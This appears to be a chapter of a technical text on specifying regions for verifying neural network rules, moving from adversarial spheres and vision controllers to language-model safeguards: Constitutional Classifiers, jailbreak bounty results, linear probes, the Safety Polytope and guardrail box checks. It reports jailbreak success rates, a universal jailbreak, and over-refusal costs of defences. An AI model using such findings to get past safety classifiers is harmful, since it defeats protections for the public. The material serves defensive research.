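Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied how this geometry affects a classifier. Their dataset, Adversarial Spheres, has two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million more. But a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors, on average only 0.18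 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The squares of the 500 coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever direction is called "north", nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator. If a network gets 1 per cent of the sphere wrong, the errors are as far as possible from the average point when they form a cap around a pole. A cap of that size starts 2.33 standard deviations north of the equator, at a height of 0.104, so a point on the equator is about 0.10 from the nearest error. On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

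In general, if a share μ of the sphere is misclassified in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The formula holds for any model. In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 means cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and for all of them the measured distances were close to this limit. On this dataset, then, making fewer errors is the only way to keep errors away from most points.

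The bound applies only to a network that makes some errors. A simpler network that adds up squares learned the task perfectly from unlimited data, as Gilmer and colleagues confirmed from its coefficients. But when they started ordinary training from a perfect network, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps while the average loss kept falling, so training to reduce average loss can break a rule that the network already satisfied.

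Real images are less constrained by this geometry. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contained 1 per cent of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits allows errors about five times as far away, so the network itself must be part of the cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

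### Training with semidefinite bounds

Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, used the same two spheres to train networks that provably obey a rule over a large region. A positive output stands for the outer sphere, and the rule is

f(x) ≤ 0 whenever ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

A network that obeys it classifies every point of the inner sphere correctly, so its recall on that class is 100 per cent.

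Linear relaxation, the method behind α,β-CROWN, gives poor bounds on a region this wide. Consider a network that applies a ReLU to each of its d inputs and adds up the results:

f(x) = relu(x₁) + … + relu(x_d).

On the ball ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the sum of d ReLU neurons, one per input, has a maximum of √d, reached when every input equals 1/√d. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each neuron is (xᵢ + 1)/2. Adding these lines gives a bound of (√d + d)/2. With 100 inputs, the true maximum is 10 and the bound is 55. The lines allow every neuron to output ½ at the centre of the ball, where they all output zero.

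A better bound comes from describing the ReLU with a product. If z = relu(x), then z is either 0 or x, so z² = zx. Summing over all the neurons gives

‖z‖² = z'x ≤ ‖z‖‖x‖,

so ‖z‖ can't exceed ‖x‖, which is at most 1. The sum of d numbers is at most √d times the length of the vector they form, so f(x) ≤ √d. That is exactly the true maximum.

Semidefinite programming finds arguments of this kind automatically. It puts the number 1, the inputs and the outputs of all the neurons in one vector v, and the matrix P = vv' holds the product of every pair of entries. All the conditions on the network are then linear in the entries of P. In addition, u'Pu is never negative for any vector u, and every row of P is a multiple of the same row. A solver can handle the first property efficiently. Dropping the second makes the problem tractable and still gives a valid upper bound, though sometimes a loose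 one.

For networks with random weights and inputs in the unit ball, Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove that the semidefinite bound stays below a constant as the network grows. Their weights shrink as the network gets wider, unlike those in the example above. They also prove that the linear bounds grow at least in proportion to d, but that proof replaces the ball with the box around it, so linear methods probably do better on the ball than this result suggests. In almost all the cases they tested, the gap between the bound and the largest output they could find was about ten times wider for the linear method than for the semidefinite one.

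They train a network to minimise classification error while requiring the semidefinite bound to be at most zero. Solving the full problem after every update would be slow, so they use its dual, where every feasible solution gives a valid bound, just as any suitable list u proved a rule for linear advice. Training can therefore adjust the dual variables and the network's weights together. After training, a standard solver recomputes the bound more precisely.

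| Inputs | Accuracy | Training (s) | Semidefinite check (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 93.4% | 22 | 3 | 106 |
| 10 | 96.9% | 48 | 2.4 | 7,484 |
| 20 | 93.0% | 206 | 10.4 | Timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 1,209 | 163 | Timed out |

α,β-CROWN took 0.4 seconds with five inputs and over two hours with ten, and it verified none of the larger networks. As in Wu and colleagues' tests, the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because training had made the semidefinite bound tight for these networks.

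The network with a proof is also less accurate. Its accuracy is 91.8 per cent, and because both classes are equally common and the inner one has no errors, it mislabels about 16 per cent of the outer sphere. Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors in an ordinary, much larger network and found none when the input had fewer than 100 dimensions. Soletskyi and Dalrymple sometimes obtained perfect classifiers, but the weights were too large for either kind of bound to prove the rule. With 40 inputs, an engineer may have to choose between a network that is probably perfect but unproven and a less accurate one with a proof.

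The method also depends heavily on the shape of the region. With the surfaces of two boxes in place of the two spheres, accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent with two inputs to 61.7 per cent with five, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The Turtlebot's obstacle rule applies to a box-shaped region with nine inputs. The method can't protect the outer sphere either, because it bounds the output over convex regions, and any convex region that contains the outer sphere also contains the inner one.

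The largest network had 40 inputs, 240 hidden neurons and about 20,000 parameters. The cost of each training step grows with the cube of the size of P. If that scaling held, a network of the same proportions for 28 by 28 images would take roughly a hundred days to train on the same chip. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suggest looking for tighter bounds on boxes in polynomial optimisation and combining their bound with branch and bound. They also hope to apply the method to control by training a policy together with a function that proves its trajectories are safe.

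### Why no list of inequalities describes a pedestrian

Even a perfect bound over a large region is useless if nobody can specify the region. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the example of a rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Defining this region in pixels would require describing every position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. They point out that anyone who could do that could write the detector by hand, without machine learning.

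A single list of linear inequalities also can't separate images with pedestrians from images without them, because it always defines a convex region. The average of a thousand photographs of pedestrians in different places is a blur with no pedestrian in it, but every polytope that contains all the photographs also contains the blur. A box is even less useful, because pedestrians can stand anywhere and wear black or white. Almost any pixel is therefore dark in some of these images and bright in others, so the smallest box that contains them all contains nearly every possible image.

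A union of many small polytopes could fit better, but someone would have to set the boundaries of each one. Researchers have instead used a second model to define the region. A verifier can then prove that a rule holds in the region this model defines, but people can only use examples to test whether it is the right region.

### Regions generated by an image model

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) defines the region by generating its images. The controller steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. The aircraft's state is two numbers, its distance from the centreline and its heading error, so "on the runway, pointing roughly ahead" is easy to write as a range for each.

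An image generator takes the two state variables and two latent variables and outputs a camera image of 8 by 16 grey pixels. The latent variables account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Attaching the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could produce. They used this range to compute a set containing every state the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps leads from it off the runway. They proved safety for every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error was reasonably small. The cells they could not prove safe were near the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing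 outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of straight ahead reaches a small area around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Those images form a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, so they have no volume, and a real image with a little noise in one pixel will almost certainly lie off the surface. To estimate how much this matters, Katz and colleagues used the verifier to find the closest generated image to each of their 10,000 training images. One generator they tried produced only views of the runway between the centreline dashes, so a valid proof based on it would still have left out every image with a dash in the middle. They used a better generator, but had to restrict its latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 because images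 near the limits of their original range contained artefacts.

An engineer could go further and prove the rule for every image within some distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues leave pixel noise, other weather and other times of day to later work. All their images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists two simplifications that made the problem tractable. The images were reduced from colour originals of 200 by 360 pixels, and the first generator was replaced by a smaller network trained to imitate it.

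The latent variables in the runway generator have no direct physical meaning, so nobody can say which conditions the range from −0.8 to 0.8 covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead train an image model whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges. It also covers lighting that changes from one step to the next, because the verifier lets the latent variables take new values at every step.

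The main test is a simulated car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The controller receives the car's speed and a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and 20 times a second it chooses how hard to brake. The table gives results for 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds. The baseline is the earlier method of Cai, Fan and Bak, which used a generator of grey images.

| Image model | Method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Undecided |
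|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour model with physical variables | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grey version is now settled. Of the 3,867 new proofs, 2,208 came from following the car forwards from its starting states, and 1,105 from also working backwards from the collision to the states that could lead to it. In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells, and they expect a full result to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. An unsafe run may be unavoidable, like the two fastest descents in VerticalCAS, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second in this model needs 25 metres to stop even at full braking.

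This is a lot of computation for a car with two state variables and a very small image. The colour results also required a change to the controller. Its original vision network uses attention, the main operation in transformers, for which verifiers have only loose bounds. With a convolutional network instead, the method proved 120 cells in ten GPU-hours, compared with 10 cells for the original. But the convolutional network estimates the distance to the obstacle less accurately, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the original.

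The new image model's output matches the simulator's images much more closely than that of earlier generators, with a fraction of the parameters. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, it scores 0.82 in colour and the earlier generator scores 0.49. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the model to the camera it replaces, and they have tested it only on simulated images. The proof has a gap if the model omits an image that the camera could take. The model can also cause a false alarm by producing an image that the camera could never take, though a person can at least inspect that image and judge whether it is realistic.

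### A second network that defines the region

Xie and colleagues use a network to recognise the region instead of generating it. They train a network g to detect stop signs and write the rule as

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The region is the set of all images for which g outputs "yes". Both networks consist of the same kinds of operation, so a verifier can treat them as one larger network with a shared input. Xie and colleagues did this with only modest changes to an existing verifier, Marabou.

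A proof establishes that f brakes at every possible image for which g outputs "yes". Concluding that the car brakes for stop signs also requires assuming that g recognises them all. If neither network recognises a snow-covered sign, the car drives past it without violating the rule. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design. They also imagine regulators or testing bodies publishing networks like g as reference standards.

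The opposite mistake is for g to output "yes" for a pattern of random noise. Then f has to brake for that pattern as well, and a verifier that searches all of pixel space is likely to find such patterns. A partial remedy is to add an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the rule can exclude it. When Xie and colleagues checked how confidently a network classified digits, the counterexamples found without this restriction were mostly noise, and none looked close to a real digit. Adding the restriction made them look much more like digits.

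The networks in these experiments were tiny. For traffic signs, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, f had 36 hidden neurons and g had 15. For each of ten types of sign, the rule required f to output that type whenever g detected it. The verifier proved the rule for every pair of networks. For handwritten digits, the verifier refuted the same kind of rule in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

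The refutations are no surprise, since nobody had trained f to agree with g. The proofs need explaining, because two separately trained networks would normally disagree on some possible image. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution is responsible. The same result would follow if g output "yes" for very few images. If it never did so, the rule would hold for any f, because no image could violate it. Before relying on such a proof, an engineer should measure how many real signs g detects.

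### Concepts from vision-language models

Training a new detector for every rule requires labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the definitions from CLIP, a model that already connects images with words. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors in the same representation space, and training has moved each image's vector towards the vector of its caption.

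The direction for "wheels" is the average of the text vectors of several captions that mention wheels. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's vector. An image counts as having a concept if that concept is stronger in it than a list of irrelevant concepts. An engineer can write rules such as "if the classifier outputs 'truck', wheels must be stronger than ears", or "if the image is metallic and has wheels but no ears, the output must be 'car' or 'truck'".

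The classifier under test has its own representation space, so Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map with an offset, Mz + m, that takes the classifier's internal vector z as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. They then check the rules on these internal vectors and leave out both the pixels and the layers that process them. With a for the direction of "wheels" and b for that of "ears", wheels are stronger than ears exactly when

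(Mz + m)'(a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖) > 0.

The length of the image's vector appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving a single linear inequality in z. A region with no usable description in pixels therefore becomes a polytope again, at least for rules built from such comparisons. If the classifier's last step is also linear, a linear program can check the rule.

In 2016, Huang and colleagues defined regions in a network's hidden layers, but only around the activations of a single image. The concept regions are much larger but rest on stronger assumptions. The directions from CLIP have to match what people mean by the words, which Mangal and colleagues test statistically. The map between the two spaces also has to be accurate, but it is fitted by least squares to a set of training images and may be wrong for other images.

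Leaving out the earlier layers creates two problems. The proof covers all internal vectors in the region, including many that no image would produce, so a counterexample may be harmless. More seriously, the rule applies only when the classifier's internal vector contains the concept. If mud on a truck's wheels or a few altered pixels produce a vector in which "wheels" is weak, the image falls outside the region. The classifier can then label the truck as a bird without breaking the rule, even though a person can still see the wheels.

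## How can a region be specified for a language model?

A language model's input is a prompt, a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the model must not help anyone make a chemical weapon. The region for this rule contains every prompt that asks for such help, whatever its length, wording or language. Inequalities on token numbers can't describe this region, because the numbers are only labels. Token 5,000 need not be any closer in meaning to token 5,001 than to token 90,000.

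### Small changes to text

Every image in a small ball around a photograph looks the same to a person, so the ball has a clear meaning, even if it covers too little. The nearest equivalent for text is the set of prompts that differ from a given one in a few tokens. But deleting "from" turns "How do I keep my dog from eating chocolate?" into a request to poison the dog, whereas translating the question into French changes almost every token and keeps the meaning. The ball therefore includes prompts that belong outside the region and leaves out most of those that mean the same as the original. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt also has about 12 trillion variants that differ in exactly two places, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

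Most verifiers need continuous inputs, so they would have to work with embeddings, the vectors that a model's first layer assigns to tokens. Only 100,000 points in that space correspond to tokens. A small enough ball around one of them contains no other, so a proof over the ball covers a single prompt and many vectors that no prompt produces. A larger ball contains other tokens, but some may have opposite meanings. "Hot" and "cold", for example, tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. Defining a neighbourhood of text that is both meaningful and tractable is an open problem, according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026).

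### From a written rule to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a description in words. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and wanted to stop those models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" lists categories of restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. The list of permitted content is there to keep the system from refusing too many harmless requests. The words become a region in four steps:

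1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).
3. The developers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless prompts and answers.
4. They train two language models on the result, one to label prompts and one to label answers.

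After each token the guarded model writes, the classifier for answers estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Training compares every estimate with the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict harm before it appears.

Let g(x) be a classifier's score for the text x, and τ the threshold. The region in practice is

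X = {x : g(x) > τ}.

Xie and colleagues defined "stop sign ahead" in much the same way and then had to prove that a second network braked throughout the region. Here the system blocks every text in X, as a shield would, so the rule holds by construction, although an implementation error during the first tests let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The remaining uncertainty is whether X contains the right texts.

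### When the classifier is wrong

As with the stop-sign detector, the classifier's mistakes are mistakes in the specification. A system follows the rule as implemented when it answers a weapons request that the classifier scored low, and it must refuse a homework question that the classifier scored high. The written categories may leave out a kind of harm, the generated examples may leave out a way of asking for something harmful, and training may put the boundary between harmful and harmless examples in the wrong place.

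The region's boundary also depends on the classifiers' thresholds, and so on how many refusals the developer will accept, which the written rule doesn't mention. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this system. For the paper's first comparison, the researchers set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

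The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real traffic and needed 23.7 per cent more computation. People competing for rewards of up to $15,000 had spent over 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak an earlier, stricter prototype. None of them got answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model, but the prototype refused too many requests to be practical. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a domain.

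Some answers look harmless alone but harmful beside the prompt that produced them. To catch these in the successor, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with its prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier only passes on suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic. It refuses nothing itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. In the final version, this first check is a simple calculation on the guarded model's activations.

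Paid attackers tried to get these systems to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a success if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 67 |
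| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 19 |
| Two stages with activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 2.5 |

The ranking is less certain than it looks because there were so few successes. If the first two systems were equally hard to break, a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. One success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the figure for the oldest system. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

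The attacks' results are better evidence. Against the separate classifiers, four attacks obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, after an average of 27 hours. Against the exchange classifier, only one attack did so, after 100 hours. Nobody found an attack on the final system that obtained all eight answers in full detail. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the plain two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Such attempts measure how hard it is to find a text on the wrong side of the border, not how many such texts exist.

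When a harm is rare, a region can cause very few wrong refusals even though almost all the conversations in it don't belong there. The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or 500 conversations in a million, which is low enough that most users would never notice. If 20 of those million conversations were really about making weapons and the classifier caught them all, the other 480 it flagged, or 96 per cent of the region, would be mistakes.

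### A flat border inside the model

The check on internal activations is a linear probe, which already specifies a region by a shape. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of activations for each token. If h is such a vector, the probe computes

p = σ(w'h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and always increases, so p exceeds the threshold τ exactly when

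w'h + b > ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

A linear probe specifies a region with a single linear inequality on the language model's internal representation h, so the region's border is flat. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed h. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score, w'h + b, over a window of consecutive tokens so that a whole exchange wouldn't be flagged because of one odd token. They found that the probe and a separate classifier tended to pick up different signals, and that the two worked better together than either did alone.

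### The Safety Polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use many such planes to enclose the activations that count as safe. Their method, the Safety Polytope, first passes h through an encoder, a linear layer followed by a ReLU, which produces a vector e(h) with 16,384 entries. The safe set is then

Be(h) ≤ d.

This region has the same form as one for polyhedral advice, except that training finds B and d from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Each inequality defines one face of the region. A vector is unsafe if it violates at least one inequality, so different faces can correspond to different kinds of harm.

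Write bₖ for the k-th row of B as a column, and κ for a margin. A safe example has to satisfy every inequality with room to spare, and adds to the loss

the sum over all faces k of max(0, κ + bₖ'e − dₖ).

An unsafe example has to break only one face, z, and adds

max(0, κ − b_z'e + d_z).

Suppose e has two entries, the faces are e₁ ≤ 1 and e₂ ≤ 1, and the margin κ is 0.5. A safe example at (0.2, 0.8) satisfies both inequalities but is only 0.2 from the second face, so its penalty is 0.3. An unsafe example at (1.8, 0.1), assigned to the first face, is far enough outside to have no penalty. An unsafe example at (1.2, 0.1), assigned to the same face, is only 0.2 outside, so its penalty is 0.3. Two further terms in the loss keep the entries of B small and most entries of e at zero.

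The algorithm assigns each unsafe example a face that it should violate. Always choosing the face the example already violates most might assign all the examples to a few faces, so the algorithm randomly reassigns examples among the faces they violate until the examples are spread more evenly. Many faces still ended up inactive.

The labels are less precise than the region's shape. For the jailbreak tests, Chen and colleagues marked every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, so even the vector for an "and" in such an answer counts as unsafe.

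The argument for a convex safe set comes from constrained reinforcement learning. If two policies each stay within a cost limit on average, so does a policy that picks one of them at random at the start of every run. The set of averages that safe policies can produce is therefore convex. Because this result is about averages over whole runs, it doesn't follow that the midpoint between the activations of two harmless sentences is harmless, or that any sentence produces that midpoint.

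### Moving activations back inside

If the vector h₀ at a chosen layer lies outside the polytope, the method looks for the nearest vector inside it:

minimise ‖h − h₀‖₁ subject to Be(h) ≤ d.

The model then continues from h instead of h₀, writes one token and repeats the process for the next. Without the encoder, the unsafe vector (1.8, 0.1) in the small example would move to (1, 0.1).

This is a projection, like the output layers that move a forbidden output to a permitted one, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. The encoder makes the constraint nonlinear and h has thousands of entries, so Chen and colleagues instead take 100 gradient steps on a sum of the distance and penalties for violations, which turns the hard constraint into a soft one at run time. Even an exact solution would constrain only the activations at layer 20, and no inequality covers the later layers that turn these activations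 into words.

The tests used three small, openly available language models and nine published kinds of attack. The last and strongest kind was used only for testing. Each model's polytope was learned from the three of the other eight that worked best against that model. General ability is measured by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, before | After | MMLU before | After |
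|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The averages do not show how much the results differed between attacks. On Qwen2, eight of the attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average after steering, but the one reserved for testing succeeded every time, both before and after, so an attacker would choose that one. On the other two models, its success rate fell from 60 to 2 per cent and from 100 to 14 per cent.

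A cruder defence than steering replaces the next token with "Sorry" whenever the vector lies outside the polytope. With Ministral, this stopped nearly every attack but cut the MMLU score from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The polytope must therefore have classified many ordinary exam questions as unsafe, though people would not consider them harmful. This error is harder to see with steering because the model can usually still answer correctly after the edit.

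Chen and colleagues acknowledge that steering also made Ministral's answers incoherent under many of the attacks. An incoherent answer is harmless, so it helps the success rate, but a refusal would be more useful to whoever reads it.

A border's accuracy on examples was a poor guide to how well it worked for steering. On Llama2, an ordinary neural classifier about the same size as the polytope labelled 97 per cent of test vectors correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the polytope. But steering with the classifier left an average attack success rate of 5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the polytope.

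Chen and colleagues also trained polytopes on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm. Although training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", some faces came to respond to particular subjects, one mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, which makes a flagged text easier to investigate. Polytopes that each had to cover all the categories labelled between 80 and 82 per cent of the test examples correctly.

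An appendix to the same paper bounds the number of examples needed to learn a polytope. For t faces with margin γ, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, it is of the order

(1/ε²) × [(t log t/γ²) × log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ)].

The bound assumes that some polytope perfectly separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, which the results on BeaverTails give little reason to expect. It also limits only the error rate on data like the training data, so it does not cover inputs chosen by someone searching for errors.

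### Whether the faces should be flat

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) asked how many faces the task needs and whether they should be flat. They trained separate constraints for each of the 14 categories in BeaverTails. They replaced the original encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a small number of active features. They then grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and initialized one face at each cluster.

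With this start, two faces were best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95 to 99 per cent on the version trained to follow instructions. Random starting directions had required between 5 and 25 faces on the older Qwen2-1.5B. On that smaller model, using fewer faces sometimes came with lower accuracy, which fell from 93 to 83 per cent for child abuse.

Uehara and colleagues read the result as suggestive evidence that a few linear directions describe each kind of harm. Even one direction may be enough. Their search with random starts began at two faces, and the score used to choose the number of clusters isn't defined for a single cluster, so the procedure could hardly have returned one. In the earlier study, one face labelled 81.2 per cent of BeaverTails correctly on Llama2, and the full polytope only 82.2 per cent. Extra faces helped much more with steering,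 where the success rate of attacks kept falling until there were 20 or 30 faces.

To test other shapes, they replaced each flat face of the polytope with a cone. A vector is unsafe if the line from the cone's tip to the vector makes an angle of less than α, the cone's opening angle, with the cone's axis. At α = 90° the cone's surface becomes a flat plane, so a flat face is a special case of a cone. They also tried cylinders. With 36 constraints for all the categories together, accuracy was 94.0 per cent for the polytope, 95.0 for cylinders and 95.6 for cones.

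Most of that gap probably comes from the scaling of the directions rather than from curvature. The cone and the cylinder rescale each direction to length 1, while the polytope's directions varied in length from 4.9 to 17.3, and Uehara and colleagues attribute its lower score to this difference. The cylinder results support their explanation. Of the cylinders' 36 radii, 27 shrank to exactly zero, and a cylinder of zero radius is a layer between two parallel planes. The cylinders therefore had mostly flat borders but still beat the polytope by one percentage point, which leaves 0.6 points that the cones' curved borders might explain. A fair comparison would rescale the polytope's directions too.

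All these figures come from test data of the same kind as the training data, without attacks or steering. In a separate trial on 482 prompts, adding a polytope to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5 to 89.3 per cent. High accuracy on BeaverTails evidently doesn't guarantee a good balance between blocking harmful prompts and allowing helpful ones in use.

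### Boxes around harmful prompts

Kezins and colleagues check a rule at every point of a region, which none of the work above does. They do this for guardrail classifiers, separate models that label a language model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a vector x, computes the score σ(w'x + b) as the linear probe does, and flags the text if the score exceeds τ.

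They ran 10,000 exchanges from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated toxic text, through each classifier, recorded the vectors just before the last step, and drew a box around them. The rule is that every vector in this box must score above τ. If the i-th entry of x ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest possible value of w'x + b is

the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ), plus b.

The formula is exact because each entry can take its worst value independently of the others. Since σ is an increasing function, the corner of the box where every entry takes its worst value also gives the lowest score. Checking whether the rule holds for the whole box takes a few thousand multiplications.

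However, a box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and three harmful prompts have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their values of w'x + b are 1, 2 and 3, so the classifier flags them all at τ = 0.5, which corresponds to a value of 0. The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first entry and from 0 to 2 in the second. At its worst corner, (1, 2), the value is −1 and the rule fails, although no prompt lies near it. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the data. The three points lie on a line, so the rotated box is the segment from (1, 0) to (3, 2), and the rule holds on it.

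For all three classifiers, the check found a counterexample in the single rotated box. It also found counterexamples with several smaller boxes drawn around clusters of prompts, and with a lower τ. The paper concludes that the classifiers have provable safety holes that ordinary testing can't rule out.

### What the counterexamples show

The verdict for the single boxes was certain before anyone computed a corner, because some of the 10,000 harmful prompts scored far below the threshold and those prompts lie in the box by construction.

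| Classifier | Threshold τ | Lowest score among the 10,000 prompts | Harmful test prompts flagged | Coverage by Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues say these prompts confirm that the holes are real. The errors are real if the labels are right, but an ordinary test on 10,000 examples was enough to find them. A single wrong label among that many examples would also make the rule fail, even if the classifier had judged the text correctly.

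For a classifier with a linear last step, a proof over the tightest convex region around the prompts' vectors is no stronger than a test on the prompts. That region is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the vectors. A linear function over the hull is always lowest at one of the prompts' vectors, so running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts already checks every point of the hull. The box adds only the space between the hull and the box's walls, and nobody knows what the vectors there mean.

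The results for the smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The clustering method can leave out isolated prompts, so the misclassified prompts may not lie in any small box. But the paper reports only one result for each set of boxes, and some boxes in a set may have passed. A more informative test would build boxes only from prompts that the classifier flags correctly, then check whether any new harmful prompt falls near a failing corner.

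The boxes also match the set of harmful prompts poorly. Kezins and colleagues built them from 9,900 harmful prompts and tested them on 100 more and on 100 harmless ones. The GPT-2 box contained 83 per cent of the new harmful prompts but also a large share of the harmless ones. A good classifier should give those harmless prompts a low score, but any low score inside the box breaks the rule. The box for Llama-3.1-8B contained few harmless prompts but only 23 per cent of the harmful ones, so a proof over it would not have covered the other 77 per cent. Using several smaller boxes raised the share of harmful prompts covered to 28 per cent at best.

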